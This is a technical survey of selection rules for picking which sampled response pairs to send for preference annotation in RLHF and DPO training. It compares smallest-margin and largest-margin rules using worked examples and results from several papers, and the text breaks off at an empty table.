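# Choosing which response pairs to annotate when many responses are sampled per prompt

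## Many sampled responses, few paid comparisons

In preference annotation, an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and records which one they prefer. Developers use these preferences to train language models towards answers that people like, usually through some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The responses cost little because a model can produce eight or thirty answers to a prompt in one go. The labels cost more because somebody has to read both answers carefully. In an area like medical assistance, every label may require expert knowledge, as Zhao and Jun (2026) note in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*.

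A developer who samples many responses per prompt but can pay for only a few comparisons has to choose which pairs to send to the annotator. A selection rule, often called an "acquisition function", is any procedure for making that choice. Published rules differ in the pairs they favor. Some choose responses of nearly equal quality, some choose responses with a wide gap in quality, and some choose responses whose scores are uncertain. Some researchers find that a random pair works about as well.

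### From a pool of responses to a trained model

The developer samples N responses to a prompt, which form the candidate pool. A selection rule picks two of them, and the annotator marks the better one. The developer then trains on that pair and the pairs from other prompts, and often repeats the process with the updated model.

The number and source of the sampled responses vary between papers. Yang, Cui and colleagues (*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, 2024) drew eight responses per prompt from the model they were training. That model is called the policy, and its responses are called on-policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) drew one response from each of 30 openly available models, from 12 families and with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. To make the responses differ more, they also told each model to follow a randomly drawn principle,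 such as honesty or helpfulness.

Both groups got their labels from models instead of paying people. Yang and colleagues used PairRM, a reward model (a model that scores responses as a stand-in for human judgement), and Melikidze and colleagues used a large language model as a judge. This is common in the field because comparing many rules takes far more labels than most research groups could buy from people. "Annotator" here therefore means a person, an AI judge or a reward model.

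The number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. N responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so eight responses form 28 pairs and thirty form 435.

One of the more expensive current methods is to pay for a judgement on every response in the pool and train on the best and the worst. Yang and colleagues describe this as the normal method in iterative preference training. If an annotator never contradicts an earlier answer, finding the best and worst of N responses takes 3N/2 − 2 comparisons for even N, rather than all N(N − 1)/2. The annotator could compare the responses two by two, then search for the best among the winners and the worst among the losers. Eight responses would need 10 comparisons and thirty would need 43, which is still a lot to pay for one training pair.

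The developer can keep annotation to a minimum by having two arbitrary responses compared. Yang and colleagues' baseline takes the first two from the pool, and Melikidze and colleagues' baseline draws two at random. The annotator does no more work than if the developer had sampled only two responses, but the rest of the pool goes unused. A selection rule is meant to find a better pair than an arbitrary one while still using only one comparison, and if possible to match the pair that would come from judging every response.

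Some recipes fit neither description. The one behind UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, has a judge score four responses, then pairs the best with a random one of the other three. Another uses no annotator. It pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family and assumes that the larger model's answer is better.

Recipes that judge responses before pairing them solve a different problem from rules that choose which pairs to label. Filtering labelled pairs may improve a dataset or shorten training, but the developer has already paid for the labels. Experiments can obscure this difference. Melikidze and colleagues computed judge scores for every response in advance to test many rules on the same data, but a developer using either of their own two rules would need judgements on only two responses per prompt.

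### Scores and preferences

To choose a pair before labelling, a rule usually needs a forecast of what the annotator would say. Most forecasts in this literature rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and turns two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

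Here σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a three-point lead gives 0.95.

Nobody observes the scores directly, so developers estimate them from labels. The usual reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. Given labelled pairs with a winner y_w and a loser y_l, the developer adjusts the model to make the following loss small on average:

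loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the winner far above the loser, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the scores when the model scores the loser far above the winner. In the second stage of classic RLHF, reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

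Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the same aim as the second stage of RLHF: a policy π that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model π_ref, which is a fixed earlier copy of the policy. A constant β sets how heavily the objective penalises straying. This problem has an exact solution:

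π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, scales it up or down according to the reward, and divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute for text. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

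r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and is the same for every response to it. When one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and drops out:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log(π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))

Everything on the right-hand side is computable from the two models. The quantity β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the implicit reward of a response, often written r̂(x, y). It is positive if the policy is now more likely than the reference model to produce that response, and negative if it is less likely. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss, which the developer averages over the labelled pairs:

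DPO loss = −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l))

Training on this loss raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. Rafailov and colleagues show that the update weights each pair by σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), so a pair has more influence when the current policy ranks the loser above the winner.

Computing the DPO loss requires a label showing which response won, but computing the size of the difference in implicit reward, the predicted margin, does not. DPO is therefore useful for selection, because the developer can compute the margin for any pair in the pool before paying for annotation. Yang and colleagues did this for all eight responses to each prompt, getting all 28 margins by subtraction from eight log ratios. They left out β because multiplying every margin by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

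If the policy is still identical to the reference model at the start of training, every ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is 0. All the pairs then tie, so a rule that ranks them by margin can't choose between them. Yang and colleagues began selecting only after a first round of DPO on existing data.

The unknown constant also cancels only between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone. An implicit reward of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show which response is better, because each is missing its own constant. Margins from different prompts can be compared without this problem, though length can still distort the comparison. The log probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes),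 so long responses can build up larger ratios. When Yang and colleagues divided by length, the ranking of pairs across their whole set of prompts changed considerably.

### Predicted margins and true gaps

A predicted margin is a model's estimate of the true gap, which is the difference in quality between two responses by the annotator's own standard. The true gap is unknown before labelling. When papers recommend "close" or "distant" pairs, these terms often refer to the predicted margin, which can be inaccurate.

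Yang and colleagues found that their policy's implicit reward predicted the annotator's choices poorly. When they took the pair with the largest predicted margin for each prompt, the annotator preferred the response with the higher implicit reward 63.10% of the time. For the pairs with the smallest margins, the figure was 55.04%, and chance is 50%. The margin therefore carried some information, but with such a model, a rule that picks small predicted margins will still collect many pairs with large true gaps, and a rule that picks large predicted margins will collect many with small true gaps. These figures describe one lightly trained policy, and a better predictor would bring predicted margins closer to the true gaps.

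The forecast and the label can differ for two reasons. One is model uncertainty (called epistemic in the literature), which is doubt about the scores that more data would remove. The other is label noise, which is disagreement or error in the annotator's answers that would remain even with better score estimates. Label noise can be large even when the annotator is a machine. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues used a fixed reward model as the annotator, which should give the same answer every time, so most of the error there probably came from the forecast.

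### Choosing within a prompt and across prompts

A developer can apply a selection rule at two levels. Within-prompt selection picks one pair from the responses to a given prompt, say one of the 28. Across-prompt selection takes one pair from each of many prompts and decides which of those pairs to label. Yang and colleagues, who call these the instance level and the corpus level, tested each level by choosing at random at the other. In later experiments they combined both levels. In each round, they used predicted margin to pick one pair for each of 10,000 prompts, then sent the 5,000 pairs that ranked best by the same measure to the annotator.

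Muldrew and colleagues chose only among prompts, because they generated exactly two responses for each prompt and so had just one pair per prompt. They sampled a large batch of prompts, generated the pairs, ranked them by the absolute difference in implicit reward, and bought labels for the pairs with the largest differences. They then retrained the policy and repeated the process until the label budget ran out. One variant first ranked the prompts by predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model's probability spreads over different possible answers, and generated pairs only for the prompts with the highest entropy.

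Melikidze and colleagues collect one comparison per prompt and use their rule only to choose which two of the 30 responses to compare. They leave the choice of prompts to future work. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses a more general loop, with M candidates and K labelled pairs per prompt, and compares random with active selection under the same labelling budget in each round. Its active rule first ranks prompts by entropy.

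Selecting for a wide margin within a prompt picks two very different answers to one question, while selecting for a wide margin across prompts may instead pick a kind of question on which answers tend to differ. Evidence for a selection rule at one level is therefore at best weak evidence for it at the other.

### Scores with error bars

A single reward model or DPO policy gives one score per response and no indication of how far to trust it. Selection rules that account for uncertainty also need an estimate of that uncertainty, and a common way to get one is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree.

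Melikidze and colleagues trained 20 small neural networks, or heads, on top of one language model whose own weights stayed fixed. Each head gives a response its own score. The mean of the 20 scores serves as the estimate r and their standard deviation s as the measure of model uncertainty. The upper and lower bounds are then

upper = r + k·s and lower = r − k·s

where k sets how cautious the bounds are. The researchers tried k = 1 and k = 2 and kept whichever worked better for each rule.

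This only works if the heads share a zero point. Suppose one head scores two responses 2.0 and 1.8 while another scores them 7.0 and 6.8. Both heads give the same preference, because it depends only on the difference of 0.2, but the standard deviation of each response's score across the heads is 2.5. To keep the heads' scores from drifting apart in this way, Melikidze and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the scores in each training pair towards zero. They also kept each head close to its random starting weights, more so early in training than later, because heads that all reach the same solution would show no disagreement even where data are scarce. Heads on the same language model can still make the same errors, so a small standard deviation does not guarantee a correct score.

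Bounds on the scores of two responses give bounds on the probability that one beats the other. The highest plausible probability that y₁ beats y₂ comes from the upper bound on y₁'s score and the lower bound on y₂'s, and the lowest comes from the opposite pair. Zhao and Jun instead put a confidence interval directly on the margin and distinguish its width from its position relative to zero. The width shows how uncertain the size of the margin is, but the winner is in doubt whenever the interval contains zero, however narrow it is. Even a wide interval leaves the winner clear if it lies wholly above zero.

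### An invented example with four responses

Later sections use the following invented numbers to compare rules. A model has produced four responses to one prompt, and an ensemble of predictors has scored them. The bounds here lie one standard deviation from each estimate.

| Response | Estimated score | Standard deviation | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
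| B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 1.7 |
| D | −1.0 | 0.4 | −1.4 | −0.6 |

If these scores were implicit rewards with β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used in training, the corresponding log ratios would be 20, 18, 5 and −10. The policy would be more likely than the reference model to produce A, B and C, and less likely to produce D. The next table lists the 4 × 3/2 = 6 possible pairs, and adding the same constant to all four scores would not change it.

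| Pair | Predicted margin | Range of the margin | Preference probability | Range of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.69 |
| A over C | 1.5 | 0.0 to 3.0 | 0.82 | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| A over D | 3.0 | 2.3 to 3.7 | 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| B over C | 1.3 | −0.2 to 2.8 | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.94 |
| B over D | 2.8 | 2.1 to 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| C over D | 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.48 to 0.96 |

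The ranges are somewhat wide because they assume that both scores are off in the directions that change the margin most. For A and C, the margin can move by 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 either way. If the two errors were independent, the standard deviation of the margin would be √(0.3² + 1.2²), or about 1.24.

The comparisons of A with B and A with C are uncertain for different reasons. Even if the estimates for A and B were exactly right, an annotator would still choose B 45% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model, and more data would not change that. The wide range for A against C comes mostly from the poor estimate of C, and labels on responses similar to C would narrow it.

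## The case for pairs the model can barely tell apart

The smallest-margin rule sends the annotator the two responses whose scores are closest. In the invented example it picks A and B, which differ by 0.2, while the next-closest pair, B and C, differs by 1.3. The rule ignores error bars, so it doesn't pick C even though C's score is by far the least certain. A developer can apply the same rule across prompts.

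The idea comes from active learning, a field of machine learning that studies which examples are worth labelling and often favours the ones a model is least sure about. Yang and colleagues applied it to DPO's implicit rewards in a paper in the Findings of EMNLP 2024. They say they have no formal theory behind the rule and offer two intuitions instead.

### Uncertain forecasts and unlearned distinctions

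One intuition for choosing near ties comes from viewing the policy as a classifier that predicts which response will win, with the margin as its confidence. For A and B the Bradley-Terry forecast is 0.55, so the label is close to a coin toss and carries 0.99 bits of information on average. For A and D the forecast is 0.95, and the label carries only 0.29 bits because it will usually confirm the model's prediction. Zhao and Jun start their theory of active preference learning from the same intuition.

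This only works if margins track the chance of guessing correctly. Yang and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that the accuracy of preference models with 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ parameters roughly followed the logistic curve. But those models learned to score responses directly, and a DPO policy's implicit reward may be less well calibrated.

The other intuition is about what training has already changed. One can rearrange the margin like this:

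r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂) = β log(π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)) − β log(π_ref(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x))

The margin therefore compares the odds of y₁ against y₂ under the policy with the same odds under the reference model. It is large if DPO has taught the policy to favour y₁. A margin near zero means the odds are about the same as before preference training, so the policy could learn something new from a label. In the example, with β = 0.1, training has multiplied the odds of A against B by e², or about 7, and the odds of A against D by e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

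But a small margin can also occur when training has changed the probabilities of both responses a lot. In the example, training has made A and B both far more likely, by similar amounts. A developer can't tell from the margin alone whether the policy hasn't yet learned to separate them or whether they are about equally good, in which case there is little to learn.

### The 2024 experiment

Yang and colleagues used 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback to train two models from the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3. The first was a supervised fine-tuned model, which served as the reference model throughout. They then ran DPO on that model to get the second, the starting policy. For each of 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they sampled eight responses from the starting policy and computed the implicit rewards.

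Within prompts, the researchers compared training on each prompt's smallest-margin pair with training on its largest-margin pair or on the random baseline. Across prompts, they kept the pairs with the smallest margins, the pairs with the largest, or a random subset. PairRM labelled the chosen pairs, and the researchers trained the starting policy on them for one epoch. They repeated this with different numbers of pairs, up to 20,000.

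They evaluated each trained policy on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's on a set of instructions. They used PairRM, the annotator, as the main judge, and GPT-4 as a second judge in case the policy had learned to exploit PairRM's quirks.

Pairs with the smallest margins did better than random pairs, and random pairs did better than pairs with the largest margins. This order held within and across prompts. Within prompts, the gaps between the three selection rules changed little as the number of pairs grew. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy overfits when it trains on pairs it is already confident about.

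The across-prompt test had 20,000 prompts with one pair each, so a budget of 20,000 labels covered every pair and the smallest-margin and largest-margin rules gave the same training set. At 15,000 labels, the smallest-margin rule left out the 5,000 pairs with the largest margins. Adding them made the policy clearly worse, so a developer using this rule here would have got a better model by stopping at 15,000 labels. The largest-margin rule left out the 5,000 pairs with the smallest margins, and adding those made the policy clearly better.

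Yang and colleagues then ran the procedure for three rounds, sampling new responses from the updated policy each time. The policy trained on the smallest-margin pairs improved in every round, while the one trained on random pairs improved moderately in the first one or two rounds and then got worse. In a run with three equal rounds, the smallest-margin policy finished with a win rate against GPT-4 of 19.57% as scored by PairRM and 13.11% as scored by GPT-4.

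The three-round test combined both levels of selection, so it can't show which one helped more. The researchers also trained a policy on all 30,000 prompts in a single round, and it performed worse than the three-round policy. They attribute the difference to across-prompt selection. But the three-round policy also trained on responses from its own updated versions, which could explain some or all of the difference.

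### How far the accuracies support the arguments

The main evidence for the uncertainty argument is how accurately the starting policy predicted PairRM's choices. Within prompts, its accuracy was 55% on the smallest-margin pairs and 63% on the largest-margin pairs. Across prompts, it was 54% and 61%. At both levels, the pairs on which the policy was less accurate were better training data, as the uncertainty argument implies.

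The difference in uncertainty was small, however. A label adds 0.99 bits of information when the forecast is right 55% of the time, and 0.95 bits when it is right 63% of the time. On average, PairRM's labels were almost as hard to predict for the large-margin pairs as for the small-margin pairs. Such a slight difference seems unlikely to explain why one set improved the policy and the other harmed it. Yang and colleagues say only that their findings "partly" support the uncertainty assumption.

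To support the argument about unlearned distinctions, they computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, on each set of selected pairs. Sets with smaller margins tended to have smaller divergences. The pairs chosen for the largest margins both within and across prompts had an average margin of 21.51 and a divergence of 16.18, far above the other sets. This is fairly weak evidence because both quantities depend on the same two models' log probabilities. Large margins require large log ratios, so some correlation would appear even if the argument were wrong.

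Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic annotator may have introduced biases they don't know about. They also assumed that every pair costs the same to label, although some pairs are harder to judge than others. That assumption probably makes the smallest-margin rule look better than it is. The experiment compared the rules only at equal numbers of labels, but if people took twice as long to judge a close pair as an arbitrary one, the same money would buy half as many labels. People may also answer less consistently on close pairs, whereas a fixed reward model is equally consistent on all pairs. The results come from one base model, one prompt dataset and one annotator.

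### Keeping the small gaps in data that already has labels

The largest set of later results in favour of small margins is about filtering pairs that already have labels. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank such pairs by implicit reward gap and train on the 10% with the smallest gaps. This saves computation but no annotation. On one dataset, the whole procedure took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on all the data.

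The models that compute the gaps are separate from the model that trains on the chosen pairs. For most experiments, Qi and colleagues computed the gaps with a DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its supervised fine-tuned predecessor. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as a reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model with DPO. The pairs came from four datasets: SHP, with 385,000 human-labelled pairs, and three synthetic datasets of 61,000 to 100,000 pairs.

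The table compares their rule with a random tenth of the data, the full dataset, and SDPO. SDPO comes from *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) and, as Qi and colleagues describe it, favours large policy margins. Scores for reward models are their accuracy on RewardBench, a set of test pairs with known winners. Scores for DPO models are their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

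| Dataset | Trained model | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | SDPO 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | Reward model | 70.56 | 68.82 | 69.23 | 70.08 |
| Skywork | Reward model | 75.88 | 71.89 | 73.06 | 78.12 |
| UltraFeedback | Reward model | 73.27 | 70.18 | 71.93 | 73.91 |
| RLHFlow | Reward model | 75.24 | 73.92 | 75.15 | 75.62 |
| SHP | DPO | 17.92 | 16.58 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | DPO | 20.56 | 19.60 | 17.46 | 18.13 |
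| UltraFeedback | DPO | 18.41 | 17.53 | 16.69 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | DPO | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.09 | 18.74 |

The smallest-gap tenth beat the random tenth in all eight comparisons. The large-margin method beat random choice every time for reward models but never for DPO. The order of the methods for DPO roughly matches what Yang and colleagues found.

Qi and colleagues state that the tenth of the pairs with the smallest gaps beat the full dataset in more than 67.5% of cases. In their reward-model scores, it did so in 11 of 20 cases, counting the four parts of RewardBench and the total for each of the four datasets. It improved most over a random tenth on hard chat questions. On reasoning, it did worse than the random tenth on three of the four datasets, and on Skywork it scored 61.38%, against 83.50% for the full data.

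A more serious problem with reading these results as support for near ties is that Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, not its absolute value. They define the gap as the labelled winner's implicit reward minus the labelled loser's. If an annotator had preferred D to A in the invented example, the gap would be −3.0, and the pair would rank ahead of A and B, whose gap is 0.2, even though the scores of A and D are as far apart as any in the pool.

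If the scoring model disagrees with more than a tenth of the labels, the tenth of pairs with the lowest gaps will all have negative gaps, meaning that the labelled loser has the higher implicit reward. Agreement above 90% would be surprising on human data like SHP. Qi and colleagues justify their rule by showing that, among pairs with gaps of zero or more, those near zero get the largest DPO updates, but the rule may select few such pairs. Their results may be better evidence about training on a model's apparent mistakes than about training on near ties. A developer also can't apply the rule before annotation, because the sign of the gap depends on the label.

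Their test of different cut-offs is consistent with this interpretation. On SHP, reward-model accuracy was 62.83% with the lowest 5% of gaps, 70.56% with the lowest 10%, 71.06% with the lowest 15% and 70.08% with all the data. One would expect to find mislabelled pairs among the most negative gaps, but the drop at 5% could also have come from using half as much data as at 10%.

### Raw or length-normalised margins

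Dividing each log ratio by response length can change which pairs look close. Suppose two responses both have a log ratio of 20, but one has 100 tokens and the other 400. The raw margin is zero, so the pair ranks first for annotation. Per token, the ratios are 0.20 and 0.05, so the pair no longer looks tied.

Yang and colleagues trained policies on pairs chosen by raw margin and by length-normalised margin, then had PairRM compare the policies' answers. When they chose the smallest margins within prompts, the length-normalised policy won 47.83% of the time, with a spread of 2.10 points over runs with different numbers of pairs. They call this a clear advantage for the raw margin, which seems a little strong because the result is only about one spread below 50%. When they chose the smallest margins across prompts, the length-normalised policy won 49.08% of the time, and they describe that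 difference as not significant.

Qi and colleagues also got better results without normalisation. On Skywork, reward-model accuracy was 75.88% with the raw gap and 74.16% with the normalised gap. Their rule favoured long responses, as the preferred responses in the selected pairs averaged 2,198 tokens, against 2,057 in the whole dataset. A signed ranking would tend to do this, because the large log ratios of long responses can also produce the most negative gaps. But length explains only some of the benefit. Training on the longest tenth of pairs gave 73.02%, compared with 71.89% for a random tenth.

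Neither study gives a reason to normalise the margin by length, and the raw margin is simpler. Both used DPO with its usual summed log ratios, though, so the result might differ for a training method that itself divides by length.

### Tests with newly bought labels

A fairer test of the rule has to choose pairs before anyone labels them. Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CoAct*, ran such a test as a baseline for their method, which combines external labels with labels the model generates itself. They sampled two responses per prompt, ranked the prompts by the absolute difference in implicit reward, and obtained labels for the 300 pairs with the smallest differences in each of four rounds. They attribute this rule to Muldrew and colleagues, but Muldrew and colleagues chose the pairs with the largest differences.

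The annotator was GPT-5, which could see the correct answers. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and the physics part of WebInstruct. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved after the last round. The final column shows a variant that first kept the 600 prompts with the highest predictive entropy and then chose the 300 of those with the smallest margins.

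| Model and task | Before training | Random | Smallest margin | Entropy, then smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23.53 | 34.57 | 37.28 | 39.41 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 4.62 | 12.07 | 11.08 | 13.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, WebInstruct | 7.69 | 9.62 | 14.53 | 14.87 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 88.39 | 93.57 | 94.03 | 94.58 |
| Qwen3 4B, MATH | 69.17 | 70.89 | 70.52 | 70.21 |
| Qwen3 4B, WebInstruct | 35.92 | 44.12 | 51.25 | 52.48 |

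The smallest-margin rule beat random choice in four of the six settings and lost on MATH with both models. Its biggest leads were on WebInstruct, but that test set has only 156 problems, so the leads of 4.91 and 7.13 points come to about 8 and 11 problems. The GSM8K result for Llama is more reliable, because the lead of 2.71 points is about 36 problems out of 1,319. The entropy filter usually helped, which suggests that it matters which prompts the close pairs come from.

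This partly replicates the across-prompt result, on tasks with checkable answers instead of open-ended instructions. It doesn't test selection within a prompt because two responses form only one pair. *Random Is Hard to Beat* doesn't test the smallest-margin rule, since its active method keeps the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The evidence for picking the closest pair from a large pool therefore still comes mostly from the 2024 experiment.

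### A small predicted margin with a large true gap

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues find that pairs with larger reward gaps consistently train better models. They assume access to a reward model that gives the true scores and select pairs by the true gap, whereas Yang and colleagues selected them by a policy's prediction. The result can be reconciled with the case for small margins if many of the pairs that a policy scores alike differ a good deal in quality.

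*Less is More* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between implicit margins and margins from an external reward model. Some pairs with large positive implicit margins have strongly negative external ones. The implicit margins of two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, correlate strongly with each other, so random error in one model doesn't fully explain the weak correlation. Different DPO policies seem to assign small margins to similar pairs, and these differ from the pairs to which the external reward model assigns small margins.

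A developer with a decent reward model could therefore look for pairs that the policy can't separate but the reward model can. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) proposes a score of this kind for ranking preference data:

alignment potential = |r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)| − |r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)|

Here r is the external reward and r̂ the implicit reward, and the method first rescales the two margins to make them comparable. Because the score uses absolute values, a developer can compute it without knowing which response won. Suppose a reward model's scores for A and B were 2.0 apart on the policy's scale. The pair would score 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, while A and D would score zero if the reward model's margin were 3.0, the same as the policy's. If the reward model's margin for A and B were also only 0.2, that pair would score zero too, and the developer would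 have little reason to pay for the comparison.

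## The case for pairs with a large quality gap

The largest-margin rule sends the annotator the two responses whose scores are furthest apart. In the invented example, it picks A and D, which have a predicted margin of 3.0. One argument for this rule is that a policy learns a lot when a label corrects a confident mistake. A separate argument is that it learns a lot from a clear contrast between a better answer and a worse one.

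The arguments differ over which label would be useful. The forecast gives A a 0.95 chance of beating D. If the annotator prefers D, the label exposes a serious mistake, which is the reason for collecting it under the error-correction argument. Under the contrast argument, the developer wants the forecast to be right, because the rule can reliably find large true gaps only if the scores are accurate.

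### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew and colleagues proposed labeling the pairs with the largest differences in implicit reward. They expected this rule to help most early in training, when the policy is still often wrong about what the annotator likes. Because of how DPO weights pairs, a confident mistake should produce a large update, though the rule also selects pairs that the policy already ranks correctly.

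In each round, they obtained labels for 128 of a few thousand pairs, then reset the policy to its original weights and trained it on all the pairs labelled so far. Resetting took extra computation but made the effect of the selection rule easier to isolate.

Because they selected only across prompts, their results don't show which two of eight responses to the same prompt a developer should compare.

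The variant that first filters prompts by predictive entropy started from four or eight times as many prompts. Muldrew and colleagues estimated the entropy of each from eight sampled responses:

entropy(x) ≈ −(1/8) · Σ log π(yₙ | x)

The sum runs over the eight samples. The researchers expected the policy's preference predictions to be wrong more often on high-entropy prompts. They used the eight samples only to rank the prompts, although the samples could have formed 28 candidate pairs.

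### Results with small models

The researchers trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model to write positive completions of film reviews and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the trained models on 1,024 test prompts. It compared each trained model's review completions with those of the model before preference training, and each trained model's summaries with summaries written by people.

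The table gives average win rates in per cent over nine random seeds. The standard errors range from 0.3 to 1.2 points.

| Task | Labels | Random | Largest margin | Entropy, then largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Reviews | 256 | 76 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews | 512 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews | 768 | 88 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries | 128 | 51 | 52 | 53 |
| Summaries | 256 | 55 | 56 | 55 |
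| Summaries | 384 | 55 | 58 | 59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 56 | 60 | 59 |

The largest-margin rule and random choice showed no clear difference after the first 128 labels, as expected when all the margins start at zero. After that, Muldrew and colleagues report that the largest-margin rule beat random choice by an average of 1 to 6 percentage points. On summaries, 384 pairs chosen by margin gave a higher win rate than 512 random pairs.

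The entropy filter helped a little on reviews when 512 or more labels were used, but made no consistent difference on summaries. Since it also requires eight extra samples per prompt, Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

The evidence for their prediction about timing is mixed. On reviews, the rule's lead over random choice shrank from 6 points to 2 as labels accumulated, although there was less room for improvement by then. On summaries, the lead grew from 1 point to 4.

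### Whether the rule finds mistakes

The error-correction argument holds only if the policy is overconfident. If its forecast of 0.95 for A over D is well calibrated, only one in twenty such labels will contradict it.

Muldrew and colleagues checked this by comparing the policy's forecasts with GPT-4's verdicts on the pairs they had labelled. Forecasts for random pairs were spread fairly evenly between confidently right and confidently wrong. Many forecasts for the largest-margin pairs were confidently wrong. The policy had trained for 50 or 70 epochs on a few hundred pairs, so some overconfidence on new pairs would not be surprising.

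But Yang and colleagues' policy was wrong on more than a third of its largest-margin pairs, and those pairs were still worse training data than random ones. That policy had already learned from thousands of varied preference examples. Muldrew and colleagues used much smaller policies, each trained on one narrow task with at most a few hundred labels. Correcting confident mistakes may be more useful at that earlier stage, but no experiment covered here varies only the training stage.

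The later tests by Xu and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they reversed the rule and chose the smallest margins.

### Learning from two weak answers

The contrast argument comes from research on a different problem, which is how to improve a model when nobody can supply better answers than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference between two answers can be enough to learn from, even if both are weak.

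They state the hypothesis in terms of a utility μ(x, y), which measures how good a response y is for a prompt x. The hypothesis is that, for some natural pairs with μ(x, y_w) > μ(x, y_l), supervised fine-tuning on the better response y_w, which trains the model to imitate it, would harm the model or at best not improve it. Preference training on the same pairs would still raise the model's performance above the level of y_w.

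In their simplest test, the researchers defined utility as the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per response. The researchers then trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training method | Headings in preferred response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
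| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings made it write fewer headings. Training it to prefer three headings over two made it write 81.1, until nearly every word was a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect, so the increase came from the difference between the responses and not from DPO in general. This kind of training also risks overshooting, because the pairs taught the model to write more headings but not how many, and it wrote far more than anyone would want.

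### From headings to general quality

Geng and colleagues found the same pattern on a much smaller scale with ordinary preference data. They removed all responses in UltraFeedback from models rated close to or above Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a public leaderboard, and called the remaining pairs UltraFeedback-Weak. They then trained two Llama models on these pairs and averaged the scores over eight benchmarks.

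| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
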